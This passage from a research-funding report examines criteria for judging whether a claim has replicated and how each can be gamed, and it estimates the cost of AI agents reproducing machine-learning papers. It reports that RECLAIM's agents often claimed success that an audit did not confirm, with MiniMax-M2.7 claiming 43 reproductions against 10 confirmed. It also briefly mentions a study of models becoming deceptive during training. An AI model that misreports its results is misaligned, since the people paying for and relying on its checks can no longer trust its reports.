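The more of the original study a replicator replaces, the more work the check takes and the more ways a true claim can fail it. Even a rerun can fail because of poor documentation. Brodeur and colleagues found that 87.5% of *Psychological Science* articles with clear instructions for using their files were fully reproducible from the final dataset, compared with about half of those with unclear or no instructions. The groups were small, and authors who write clear instructions may also write better code, but some of the failures probably had nothing to do with whether the claim was true.

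Testing a claim on new data adds the risk that an unlucky sample will make a true claim fail. Suppose method A's true lead is two points, and the payer requires a lead of at least one point on a new test set. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 15% of questions, the claim will pass about 79% of the time with 1,000 questions. With 4,000 questions, it will pass about 95% of the time, but someone has to write and label four times as many questions. Unlucky samples account for some of the failures in SCORE's replication study.

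A payer who requires a claim to hold in a new setting may be asking for more than the team claimed. If the team says only that method A wins in English, the payer could give extra credit for success in French instead of making it a condition of the original credit.

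## Deciding whether a result has replicated

Once the replicator reports a result, the payer needs a rule for deciding whether the original claim has replicated. Suppose the original team reported that method A beats method B by 2.0 points, with a standard error of 0.8. (The standard error is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance.) A replicator with new test data finds a lead of 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.4. A is ahead again, but by about a third as much. This result counts as a success under some common criteria and a failure under others.

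In the formulas below, o and r are the original and replicated leads, and sₒ and sᵣ are their standard errors. An estimate's z-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a result is significant at the conventional 5% level if its z-value is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

### Significance, intervals and pooling

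The most common criterion is significance in the same direction. If the original lead was positive and significant, the replication succeeds when its lead divided by its standard error, r/sᵣ, is at least 1.96. Here the ratio is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so the claim fails. This criterion ignores the size of the lead, so a replicated lead of 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.04 would pass. Its defenders argue that a replicator should test what the original team claimed, even if that was only a lead above zero.

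Another option is to require the original effect to lie inside the replication's confidence interval, so that |o − r| ≤ 1.96sᵣ. The interval runs from −0.08 to 1.48, which excludes 2.0, so the claim fails again. However, this criterion treats the original estimate as exact. The reverse criterion requires the replicated effect to lie inside the original's confidence interval, which runs from 0.43 to 3.57. The claim passes, but this time the replication is treated as exact.

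The prediction interval allows for error in both studies. The claim passes if |o − r| ≤ 1.96√(sₒ² + sᵣ²), where o and r are the leads in the original study and the replication, and sₒ and sᵣ are their standard errors. The two leads differ by 1.3 points, which is within the limit of 1.75, so the claim passes. This shows only that chance could explain the difference. An equivalence test requires evidence that the two leads are close. Here the 90% confidence interval for their difference runs from −0.2 to 2.8 points, so the payer can't conclude that they match unless a gap of 2.8 points counts as a match.

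A fixed-effect meta-analysis pools the two studies and gives more weight to the more precise one. The pooled lead is (o/sₒ² + r/sᵣ²)/(1/sₒ² + 1/sᵣ²), with a standard error of 1/√(1/sₒ² + 1/sᵣ²). This gives 0.96 points with a standard error of 0.36, so z is 2.7 and the claim passes. A stricter method adds the two studies' one-sided p-values and requires a total below 0.035. The total here is 0.046, so the claim fails.

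### Small telescopes, sceptics and Bayes factors

Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015) proposes testing whether the replication is consistent with an effect that the original study could have detected. The benchmark is the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, which is about 1.52sₒ, or 1.22 points. The replication fails if it shows that the true lead is smaller than this benchmark, or r + 1.645sᵣ < 1.52sₒ. Here the left side is 1.36, so the replication doesn't fail. *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* describes a stricter version that also requires significance, under which this result would not support the claim.

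Held (2018), in *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies*, imagines a sceptic who expects the lead to be near zero. The first step finds how sceptical this person must be for the original result to just fail to convince them. At the 5% level, the variance of the sceptic's belief is τ² = sₒ²/(zₒ²/1.96² − 1), where zₒ is the original z-value. In the example τ is 1.01 points. The second step checks whether the replication would surprise the sceptic, by comparing r/√(τ² + sᵣ²) with 1.96. The ratio is only 0.64, so the sceptic has no reason to change their mind.

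To get a measure that doesn't depend on the 5% level, Held finds the level at which the replication would just succeed. The z-value for that level solves (zₒ²/z² − 1)(zᵣ²/z² − 1) = sₒ²/sᵣ², and the matching two-sided probability is the sceptical p-value. It is always larger than the p-value of either study. In Held's example, both studies are significant at 5%, but the effect is 0.57 in the original and 0.33 in the replication, and the sceptical p-value is 0.083. *The Assessment of Replication Success Based on Relative Effect Size* (Held, Micheloud and Pawel, 2022) later recalibrated the method, and the default cut-off is now 0.123. Held's example passes at that cut-off, but method A, with a sceptical p-value of 0.23, does not.

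The replication Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the replicated lead. The first is that there is no lead, in which case r should vary around zero with variance sᵣ². The second is that the original study was right within its margin of error, in which case r should vary around o with variance sₒ² + sᵣ². The Bayes factor is the probability density at r under the second hypothesis divided by the density under the first. Here it is 0.72, so the result slightly favours no lead and the claim fails. *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) combines this approach with Held's, comparing the predictions of a sceptic with those of an advocate who accepts the original result.

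The table applies each criterion to the example. It shows the lead the replicator would have to find to pass, whether the 0.7 lead the replicator found passes, and the chance of passing if the true lead is zero or 1.0. The last column gives the share of papers that met the criterion in SCORE's replication study, which could apply these criteria to between 132 and 164 papers.

| Criterion | Lead needed to pass | Verdict on 0.7 | Passes if true lead is 0 | Passes if true lead is 1.0 | SCORE papers passing |
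| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significant, same direction | 0.78 | Fail | 2.5% | 71% | 49% |
| Original effect in replication's interval | 1.22 to 2.78 | Fail | 0.1% | 29% | 29% |
| Replicated effect in original's interval | 0.43 to 3.57 | Pass | 14% | 92% | 39% |
| Prediction interval | 0.25 to 3.75 | Pass | 27% | 97% | 51% |
| Pooled estimate significant | 0.38 | Pass | 17% | 94% | 75% |
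| Sum of p-values below 0.035 | 0.76 | Fail | 3% | 73% | 42% |
| Small telescopes, without significance | 0.56 | Pass | 8% | 87% | 69% |
| Sceptical p-value below 0.123 | 1.15 | Fail | 0.2% | 36% | 49% |
| Replication Bayes factor above 1 | 0.75 | Fail | 3% | 73% | 50% |

### How an author could exploit each rule

An author who knows that the payer will use a prediction interval has a reason to publish an imprecise estimate. Suppose the team collects about a third less data, so that its standard error rises from 0.8 to 1.0. A lead of 2.0 is still just significant, but the prediction interval now runs from −0.1 to 4.1, so a replication that finds no lead will confirm the claim. The chance of a false pass rises from 27% to 61%. Under small telescopes, by contrast, collecting less data raises the lead needed to pass from 0.56 to 0.86.

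Under either rule, a small replication also helps the author. If the replicator's standard error were 1.5, the claim would pass the small-telescopes test even if B came out a point ahead. Requiring significance as well removes this advantage, because a noisy replication then makes the claim less likely to pass.

Pooling rewards an author for exaggerating. If the team tries different analyses until the lead grows to 2.8 points with the same standard error, the replicated lead needed for a significant pooled estimate drops from 0.38 to 0.18. *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure* calculates this minimum for real studies. If the replication were no larger than the original, the exaggerated claim would pass even if B led by half a point in the replication, and 77% of such false claims would pass. The sceptical p-value has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Exaggerating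 lowers its required lead from 1.15 to 0.86, but the replication must always reach a z-value of at least 1.54 by itself. Exaggerating raises the required lead under the prediction interval and the replication Bayes factor.

A rule that the original effect must lie in the replication's interval is hard to exploit but unfair to honest teams. If both studies in the example measured the same true lead without bias, the claim would fail 38% of the time, and a larger replication would raise that rate.

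If replication requires only a significant result in the same direction, a team can't game the criterion by changing the original estimate, but it can exploit it with trivial claims. Two different methods almost never perform exactly equally well, so nearly every comparison is significant with a big enough test set, and a team that guessed which method was better would pass about half the time. *Replicability* (2025) argues that a claim of a nonzero effect is scientifically empty and that researchers should instead show that the effect exceeds a threshold of relevance.

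The sensible default for a payer is therefore to judge the replication by itself against a minimum lead set in advance. The payer can pass the claim if the whole confidence interval lies above the minimum, fail it if the whole interval lies below, and otherwise ask for more data. With a minimum of one point, the payer in the example would ask for more data, because the interval from −0.08 to 1.48 includes one. For payers who want to know something other than whether the lead is big enough, FORRT, an organisation that provides training in open research, lists criteria by the question each one answers.

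The payer should also choose the criterion before seeing the result. Four of the nine criteria in the table would count the claim as replicated, so a payer who chose afterwards could pick the answer they wanted. Researchers who run replication projects face the same temptation. *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor and Nax, 2026) examined 31 such projects and found signs that they selectively report extreme success rates when they judge success by whether the two confidence intervals overlap. The evidence is a pattern in a funnel plot, and such patterns can have other causes.

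### Half of SCORE's papers, or three quarters

The 49.3% replication rate for SCORE's 164 papers weights each paper equally and counts a result as replicated if the new result is statistically significant in the same direction as the original. Tyner and colleagues' *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* also reports a rate of 55.1% for the 274 claims in those papers. The claims date from 2009 to 2018, and their selection depended partly on which studies teams could feasibly repeat. On replication, 40.4% of the papers had a null result, and 9.7% had a significant result in a different pattern from the original.

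The study's success rate across thirteen criteria was lowest (28.6%) when the original effect had to lie in the replication's interval and highest (74.8%) when results were pooled. Part of this spread arises because some statistics can't be calculated for every study, so the criteria were applied to different subsets of papers. Most of the criteria gave fairly similar results for which papers had succeeded, with a median correlation of 0.51. Researchers' own opinions of whether a finding had replicated almost always matched statistical significance (a correlation of 0.98).

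The typical effect also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage would occur even in honest research, because SCORE selected positive results, and studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to be positive.

Because of shrinkage, replicators who plan their sample around the original estimate can end up with too little power. A replicator who wants an 80% chance of detecting A's lead of 2.0 points needs a standard error of about 0.71. With that standard error, the chance of detecting a true lead of 1.0 is 29%. Vu (2023) shows that the usual way of setting power should be expected to make replication rates fall short of their target. In a post on the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn calculates that even if every original study had 80% power, one in five replications reported to have 80% power would have less than 50%.

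SCORE's replications were large enough to have a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. But if the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with SCORE's median of about 550 participants would find a significant effect only about 65% of the time, so about a third of true claims of that size would go unrewarded.

### When one replication can't settle the matter

van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested the criteria on simulated studies with the sample sizes found in SCORE. They assumed that every original result was significant, as nearly all published ones are, and varied the true effect from a correlation of zero to 0.5. They conclude that one original study and one replication often hold too little information for a reliable verdict, and they advise against most of the criteria at typical sample sizes.

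Pooling did worst when there was no effect. With the smallest replications, the standard pooled estimate was significant in up to 72.8% of cases, because the original study had been selected for significance. The sceptical p-value wrongly indicated success in up to 20.8% of cases, far more than the 0.2% in the example of method A, where the original study is much less precise than the replication. The prediction interval performed poorly unless both samples were large. Even a replication with 10,000 participants could not compensate for an original study with only 97. The equivalence test worked only when both studies had more than about 2,000 participants.

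The results are better for a payer who only wants to know whether there is an effect. Significance in the same direction confirmed fewer than 4.8% of claims with no effect and nearly all claims with correlations of 0.3 or more. Small effects were harder to confirm, and replicators needed about 2,200 participants to detect a correlation of 0.1 reliably. Van Aert and his co-authors, two of whom also contributed to SCORE's replication study, count a criterion based on similarity as wrong if it rejects an original false positive whose true effect was zero in both studies, even though a payer would want to reject that claim.

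van Aert and colleagues suggest running several replications, or ignoring a small original study. They also favour meta-analysis methods that correct for the original study's selection. When they applied several methods to 225 pairs of studies from SCORE, the combined effect was significant in 59.2% of pairs with one method that corrects for selection, 72.9% with another and 81.3% with ordinary pooling. A further analysis tried to classify each effect as zero, small, medium or large. It was inconclusive for 22.7% of pairs overall and 36.6% in psychology, where original samples were small.

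### Noise in machine learning results

In machine learning, a score's uncertainty comes from the training run as well as the test questions. Suppose that A's and B's scores each vary between training runs with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The original standard error of 0.8 would then correspond to five runs of each method, and the replication's standard error of 0.4 would correspond to twenty runs of each.

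Comparing A's best run with B's average, as in the earlier example with 20 seeds, inflates A's lead. Even with five runs, it adds about 1.16 standard deviations, or 1.5 points here, so a true lead of 0.5 points would look like 2.0. Comparing the best run of each method is fair only if both had the same number of runs and their results vary equally. With ten runs of A and three of B, the comparison favors A by about 0.7 standard deviations.

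Besides the random seed, the score depends on how the team divided its data between training and testing, and on how it tuned settings such as the learning rate. Suppose seeds contribute a standard deviation of 0.5 points, data splits 1.0 and tuning 0.6. A team that tunes once, keeps one split and runs 20 seeds of each method would report a standard error of 0.16 points for the lead. With fresh splits and tuning for each method, the lead would typically move by about 1.7 points. Using the same splits for A and B reduces this movement if an easy split helps both methods equally. To measure the remaining uncertainty, the replicator has to vary the splits and repeat the tuning as well.

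*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) proposes a criterion that accounts for variation between training runs. It uses P(A>B), the probability that method A scores higher than method B when both are retrained with a different data split and different starting weights. The replicator estimates this probability by running the methods in pairs and calculating the share of pairs in which A scores higher. The replicator then uses a test based on the Mann–Whitney test, which compares rankings instead of averages, to decide whether the probability reaches a threshold γ.

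If scores follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 1.3 points assumed above, a true lead of 2.0 means A wins about 87% of pairs, and a lead of 0.7 means it wins about 65%. A payer who set γ at 0.75 would want to credit the first claim and reject the second. Bouthillier and colleagues prefer this measure to a minimum lead in points, because that minimum depends on the problem. But a payer may still need a minimum lead, because if scores barely vary between runs, A could win 99% of pairs with a lead too small to matter.

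The number of runs needed depends mostly on the true lead. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the replicator needs about 8 runs of each method if the true lead is 2.0 points, and about 53 if it is 0.7. Showing that a true lead of 2.0 is more than one point takes about 26 runs of each. For the Mann–Whitney test, a standard formula gives about 29 runs of each method to distinguish a 75% chance of winning from a 50% chance, with a 5% risk of each type of error. Many teams can't afford this many runs of a large model.

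*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) addresses the problem that results in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, often rest on too few runs. It recommends reporting intervals instead of single averages, and averaging only the middle half of scores so that a few extreme runs matter less. Agarwal and colleagues obtained the scores of individual runs from the researchers behind earlier papers. A payer could require the same scores from a claimant, because an average alone doesn't show how much the runs varied.

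### Noise in language model evaluations

People who evaluate language models often compare finished models without retraining them, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. The first way to reduce it is to compare the models question by question. In the earlier example of a new test set with 1,000 questions, exactly one of the two methods was right on 15% of them, which gives the lead a standard error of about 1.2 points. If both methods are right about 70% of the time and the replicator treats their scores as unrelated, the standard error is 2.0 points. The replicator would then need nearly three times as many questions to match the precision of the question-by-question comparison.

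Questions can also come in groups, for example ten about each of 100 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. If the differences between the models have a correlation of 0.2 within each passage, the 1,000 questions carry only about as much information as 360 independent ones. A replicator who ignores the grouping will report a standard error that is too small and reach confident verdicts too often.

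Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but it doesn't make the questions more representative. If the 1,000 questions in the test happen to favor A, asking each one a hundred times will only measure that advantage more precisely.

### Paying by degree

Under a pass-or-fail rule based on significance, a replicated lead of 0.79 points earns full credit and one of 0.77 earns nothing, although the 0.02-point difference is small compared with the standard error of 0.4. The payer could reduce the role of luck by paying in proportion to the result. Held also intended the sceptical p-value as a graded measure, so a payer could base graded payments on it.

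A simple scale would give no credit for a replicated lead of zero or less and full credit at 2.0 points, rising evenly in between. The 0.7-point lead would earn 35%. False claims would earn 8% on average, compared with 2.5% under the significance rule, because half of them will show some lead by chance. A claim with a true lead of 1.0 points would earn 50% on average, compared with 71% under the significance rule. Starting the credit at 0.4 points and reaching full credit at 1.6 would cut the average for false claims to 2.8% and keep the average for the true claim at 50%. The 0.7-point lead would then earn 25%.

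Whether the scale uses the replicated lead itself or its ratio to the original lead affects what teams claim. A ratio discourages exaggeration, but it also encourages teams to claim too little. A team that believes its true lead is 2.0 points could announce 1.0 and be almost sure of full credit. Rewarding the replicated lead itself avoids this, although whoever sets the reward has to decide how much a point is worth on each benchmark.

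The payer could also award credit in proportion to the probability that the claim is true. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims with gaming, 53% of announced claims were true. Multiplying the corresponding odds by the replication Bayes factor of 0.72 lowers the probability for method A to 45%, so the team would receive 45% of the credit. This approach uses all the evidence, but the amount depends heavily on the starting probability, which the payer would have to estimate for each field and the claimant would have a strong incentive to dispute.

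The payer can also release part of the credit and keep the rest in escrow until a second replication. If the second replication also found a lead of 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.4, the average of the two would have a standard error of 0.28 and a z-value of 2.5, which is significant. But retesting claims that fail also helps false claims. If the payer tests for significance after the first replication and again after combining both, a false claim's chance of passing rises from 2.5% to about 4%. To prevent this, the payer has to fix the number of replications beforehand or use a stricter cut-off for each test.

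## What it costs to check machine learning papers, and how long it takes

In the earlier example, showing that method A's lead was more than one point took about 26 training runs of each method. Someone has to pay for those runs, supervise them and wait for them to finish. Most checks machine learning researchers have tried so far are less demanding. They reuse the original data, so they are reproductions, and a payer who also wants new test data would probably have to spend more.

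### What volunteers have managed

According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the computer scientist Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018. Participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. A course at the University of Amsterdam built its curriculum around the challenge, so students did some of the work.

Machine learning conferences mostly reward novelty, which a reproduction lacks, so the challenge's organisers kept adding incentives. They moved the reports to a better-known journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), in 2023 and held their own conference in 2025. In 2026 the challenge became an official track at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. All of these incentives go to the replicators, while the original researchers keep their credit whatever the report finds.

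NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* sets a deadline of 30 September 2026 for TMLR to accept reports that will be presented at the conference that December. A team that picked a paper from the December 2025 conference therefore had under ten months to run the experiments, write them up and get through peer review. An author whose credit depended on that report would wait about as long, if a volunteer chose their paper at all.

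NeurIPS has also tried to make papers easier to check. In 2019 it introduced a checklist on which authors state what they have documented, and a policy that encouraged them to release code. Pineau and her co-organisers reported that about three quarters of accepted papers came with code that year, up from about half the year before. Code sharing was already becoming more common, so the policy may not account for the whole increase. The checklist relies on authors to describe their own work accurately.

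Iversen, Nasri and colleagues note in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* that reviewers rarely verify these checklists. They had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers with their code. Of these papers, 87 had released code, but only 8% of papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. A payer who accepts a repository link as evidence that a claim can be checked will therefore often be wrong.

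The best-known figure for human reproduction comes from Edward Raff, who tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that he succeeded with 162 of them, or 64%. In 2020 Raff studied how long reproduction takes using survival analysis, a set of methods for data in which some cases are unfinished. Someone who abandons a paper after six months might have succeeded in the seventh, so we know only that reproducing it would take longer than six months. A payer has the same problem and needs to set a deadline, because a paper that hasn't been reproduced may still be reproduced later.

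Laboratory experiments are much slower and more expensive to check than machine learning papers. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated experiments from prominent cancer papers, took about eight years and cost about $2 million. It planned 193 experiments and completed 50, at about $40,000 per completed experiment. None of the original papers gave enough detail for the team to repeat its experiments without asking the authors, and waiting for replies caused part of the delay.

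### Agents that reproduce papers

AI agents could replace much of this labour. In *PaperBench*, an early test, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to rebuild 20 machine learning papers from scratch and graded them on 8,316 small tasks. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now well out of date, scored 21.0% on average. The score gave credit for partial work, so this doesn't mean the agent reproduced a fifth of the papers. Salunkhe and colleagues say that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an easier test in which agents rerun released code that is known to work.

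RECLAIM (September 2026) is more useful to a payer because it includes papers whether or not their authors released working code. Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Before any agent started, they set one number to reproduce for each paper (such as a test accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images), a tolerance and a computing budget. The number came from the cheapest experiment in the paper that supported its main claim.

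The strongest of the four agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34 papers (41%) that came with code, data and trained weights. It reproduced 9 of 33 (27%) when the weights were missing and it had to train the model itself, and 4 of 33 (12%) when the code was missing and it had to implement the method from the paper's description. Another agent, Muse Spark 1.2, did slightly better on papers without code, at 15%.

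RECLAIM has roughly equal numbers of each kind of paper, but NeurIPS doesn't. Of the 687 papers whose releases a separate AI classifier verified, 33% came with everything, 44% lacked model weights and 13% lacked code. Weighted by those shares, the strongest agent's overall rate on papers it could attempt would be about 30%. This estimate may be too high for the whole conference, because RECLAIM excludes papers that need more than 96 hours on an H100 (a widely used AI chip) or paid access to a commercial model. It may also be too low for the best current agents, because the team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money.

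These rates are far below Raff's 64%, although he also worked without the authors' code. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Raff worked on older papers and could return to a paper as often as he liked, while each agent had one attempt. But people usually know when they have given up on a paper, whereas agents often report success when they have failed. RECLAIM's agents claimed success in 128 runs, and the audit confirmed only 73 reproductions. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the audit confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underclaimed, reporting 19 when the audit confirmed 27.

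The auditor, itself a language model, traced each number back to the run that produced it and gave no credit for numbers copied from the paper. Human graders scored the same runs without seeing its verdicts, and their agreement with the auditor had an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the auditor's passes that the humans also passed with the share of the humans' passes that the auditor also passed. If those two shares were equal, the humans would have rejected about 13 of the 73 confirmed reproductions and passed about 13 that the auditor had not confirmed.

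Hans and Bilionis (2026) report a much more favourable result in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. According to the summary in *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, they ran a coding agent 12 times on four papers, and it matched all 158 of the targets it recorded. Their system didn't let the agent finish until its files contained evidence for every target, which may prevent the early stopping seen in RECLAIM. But the agent divided the same paper into different targets on different runs, whereas RECLAIM fixed the target beforehand. Whoever pays for a replication can't let the replicator decide what counts as the claim, and four papers are too few to predict how the method would do on a whole conference.

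### Why the agents stopped

More computing time would probably not have helped RECLAIM's agents much. Failed attempts used 29% of their budgets on average. On the papers with the largest budgets, the four agents made 48 attempts, used 6% of the available time and succeeded once.

The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 24, the agent couldn't build the software. Some of those failures had nothing to do with the papers, because certain packages weren't available for the type of processor in the team's computers.

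In 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. These are the cases where a payer would most want to know whether the paper was wrong, but Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell. Nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines, and a different random seed or chip could explain the gap.

Rebuilding a method from a paper's text is difficult for agents, but unlike a rerun, it tests whether the text describes the method well enough to get the result. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), who study reproduction in the social sciences, point out that scientists communicate through publications, not code. If only the authors' program gives the result, readers of the paper haven't learned what produced it.

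### Nineteen days and 2,226 papers

The AI company Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, ran a much larger experiment from 15 July to 2 August 2026 (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). They invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Participants published a logbook of each attempt, and an automated judge gave a verdict on every claim.

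Under the Hugging Face rules, the judge awarded two points for fully reproducing a claim, two for fully falsifying it, one for a toy-scale reproduction and none for anything else, including an honest "inconclusive". Equal points for success and failure removed the usual reason to prefer one of those answers. Participants could also earn full points after replacing an expensive commercial model with a similar open one, as long as the model wasn't the paper's own contribution. This makes the check cheaper, but a failure may then show only that the claim depends on the original model.

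Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, from which the project extracted 35,908 claims. Of these papers, 51% had at least one claim verified, which is a low bar given an average of 16 claims per paper. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers (12%), and 23% of papers had at least one claim falsified or contested.

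Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, or 11% of the total. The rate must be higher among papers that more than one team attempted, because papers with only one attempt can't have conflicting results. If a payer had relied on one team's check, the credit for those 242 papers would have depended on which team did it.

Some of the problems were real. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a training objective that differed between the code and the theory, and an evaluation distorted by the blank tokens that pad texts to equal length. Authors confirmed several findings and began making corrections. But further review overturned some of the claimed falsifications. Salunkhe and colleagues say the organisers rechecked all of them, which must have taken a lot of expert time, since about 500 papers had a falsified or contested claim.

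A reproduction in the challenge could involve very little work. One paper examined how models become deceptive during training and how well probes of their internal activity detect the deception. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the participant JIghomena gave a different model five mathematics problems and recorded its accuracy and the length of its answers. This test had almost no bearing on the paper's claims, but JIghomena estimated that it would earn two points as a toy-scale reproduction.

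The leaderboard also rewarded volume. According to an unconfirmed recount posted in reply to the runner-up, ProCreations, the winner had 363 logbooks in 19 days, or about 19 a day. It lists 1,770 claims as verified, 160 as falsified and only 8 as inconclusive. A person could not have examined that many experiments closely in that time, so the verdicts depended almost entirely on the agents and the automated judge.

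### The price of a full rerun

SAI Labs, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, used agents to examine all 168 papers that ICML 2026 chose for oral presentation, about 0.7% of submissions. The agents downloaded the code and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with each claim in the paper.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) that SAI completed 105 reproductions. The agents confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in 8. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same two counts for the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims. 程 describes the 58 papers outside the group of 34 as impossible to reproduce, which is too strong because they could include a paper with 40% of its claims confirmed.

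Many of the failures also occurred because SAI's agents did not run or finish the experiments. The median paper had 28–30% of its claims confirmed, but this rose to 42–50% when SAI excluded experiments that its agents never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

SAI also estimated what a complete rerun of each paper would cost at Google Cloud's list prices. The median was about $8,900, or about $1,800 per claim for a paper with five claims. Seventeen of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. Those 17 alone bring the average to about $36,000 or more, four times the median.

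RECLAIM's 396 attempts were far cheaper, costing $4,835 in total, or about $12 each. Computing made up 78% of the cost, and the language models made up the rest. Because most attempts failed, the cost per confirmed reproduction was $66. Even if the agents had used their whole budgets, computing would have cost about $51 per attempt.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of papers and from prices, since RECLAIM counted an hour on an H100 at $2, but most of it probably comes from the choice of experiment. RECLAIM needed one number from the smallest experiment that supported the main claim, while SAI's estimate covers everything in the paper. This difference in scope is another reason to attach credit to single claims. In the earlier example, researchers who gamed the system announced 450 claims. One RECLAIM-style attempt at each would cost about $5,400 in total, while fully rerunning 450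 papers like those in SAI's sample would cost at least $16 million.

### Human review and waiting

The $66 per confirmed reproduction leaves out human work. People audited RECLAIM's tasks before the agents started, and only 20 of the 100 papers stated their computing needs clearly enough to use directly. Someone should also review the verdicts if money or a career depends on them. If an expert spent an hour on each run, at $60 an hour, reviewing all 396 runs would cost $23,760, nearly five times as much as the runs themselves. That would raise the cost per confirmed reproduction to about $390. Reviewing only the passes would raise it to about $126, but would not protect authors whose correct claims failed.

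The cost of the ICML challenge is harder to estimate. Hugging Face gave out 750 grants of computing credit within the first three days, at $20 each, and offered $4,000 in prizes. That comes to $19,000, or less than $3 per logbook. Participants paid for the rest of the computing and for most of their agents' work, and they volunteered their time. Someone who needed checks all year round could not count on participants to contribute this much money and time.

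Agents shorten the wait more reliably than they cut the cost. RECLAIM attempts averaged about five hours on an H100, and the largest budget, 96 hours, would take four days on one chip or 12 hours on eight. The ICML challenge covered more than 2,000 papers in less than three weeks. When checks are this fast, settling disputes is likely to take longer than the checks themselves, because authors have to reply, reviewers have to read logs and someone has to rerun the experiment.

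### What an agent's failure proves

A payer who withholds credit after one failed attempt is treating the failure as evidence against the claim. That evidence is stronger the more often the replicator succeeds when a claim is true. Suppose again that 53% of announced claims are true and that the check wrongly passes 5% of false ones. The table compares the careful replicator from the earlier example, who confirms 90% of true claims, with RECLAIM's strongest agent. It assumes that every claim in RECLAIM was true. If some were false, the agent is a little better than the table shows.

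| Replicator | True claims confirmed | Chance that the claim is true after a pass | Chance that the claim is true after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful replicator | 90% | 95% | 11% |
| Agent with code, data and weights | 41% | 90% | 41% |
| Agent without weights | 27% | 86% | 46% |
| Agent without code | 12% | 73% | 51% |

A pass is informative in every row, but a failure by an agent without code lowers the chance that the claim is true only from 53% to 51%, which is too small a drop to justify refusing credit. The 5% rate of false passes is also a guess, because RECLAIM contains no claims known to be false and so can't be used to measure how often an agent would confirm a false claim.

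Repeating the attempt is cheap, but it doesn't solve the problem. If the agent with full materials tried five times and one success were enough, about 93% of true claims would pass for about $61 each, but the pass rate for false claims would also rise, from 5% to 23%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If a missing file or an ambiguous sentence stopped the first attempt, it will probably stop the others too, and copies of the same model are especially likely to fail together.

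Wang and colleagues, whose agents reproduced the study of stars near the galactic centre, distinguish several reasons for a failed reproduction. The agent may make a mistake in the calculation, the paper may not specify its method fully, or the agent may find every detail it needs without understanding how they fit together (*ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты*, 2026). None of these means the original result is false, but an incomplete description is the authors' fault, and a payer could reasonably hold back the credit until they fix it.

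Failures that come with a specific fault are much more useful. SAI's agents found a paper that reported training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, while the released version had trained 6.31%. Anyone with the files can confirm this in a few minutes, even if the agent that noticed it is unreliable. In the audit by Iversen and colleagues, 11 machine learning researchers examined 120 of the agent's findings, each tied to a particular place in the code and the paper. They judged only 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial.

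A payer could therefore release credit when an agent reproduces the claim and a reviewer accepts the logs, but refuse it only when a person has confirmed a specific fault. If a replication fails without an explanation, the payer would hold the credit until a better replicator tries the claim. With agents like RECLAIM's, the payer would be holding credit for most claims, including most of the true ones.

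## Choosing which claims to replicate

Few payers can afford to replicate every claim. *Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Dutch research funder NWO set aside €3 million for replication studies in 2016 and could fund only about 10% of the proposals it received each year. A payer with a fixed budget needs a rule for choosing claims and must decide what credit to give the rest.

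### What a check is worth

A check is useful to the people who rely on a claim only if the result could change what they do. Suppose a claim is true with probability p. Anyone who uses it, for example by building method A into a product, gains V if it is true and loses L if it is false. Without a check, the average gain from using the claim is pV − (1 − p)L, so people should use it only if that is positive. With a perfect check, they would use it only when it is true, for an average gain of pV.

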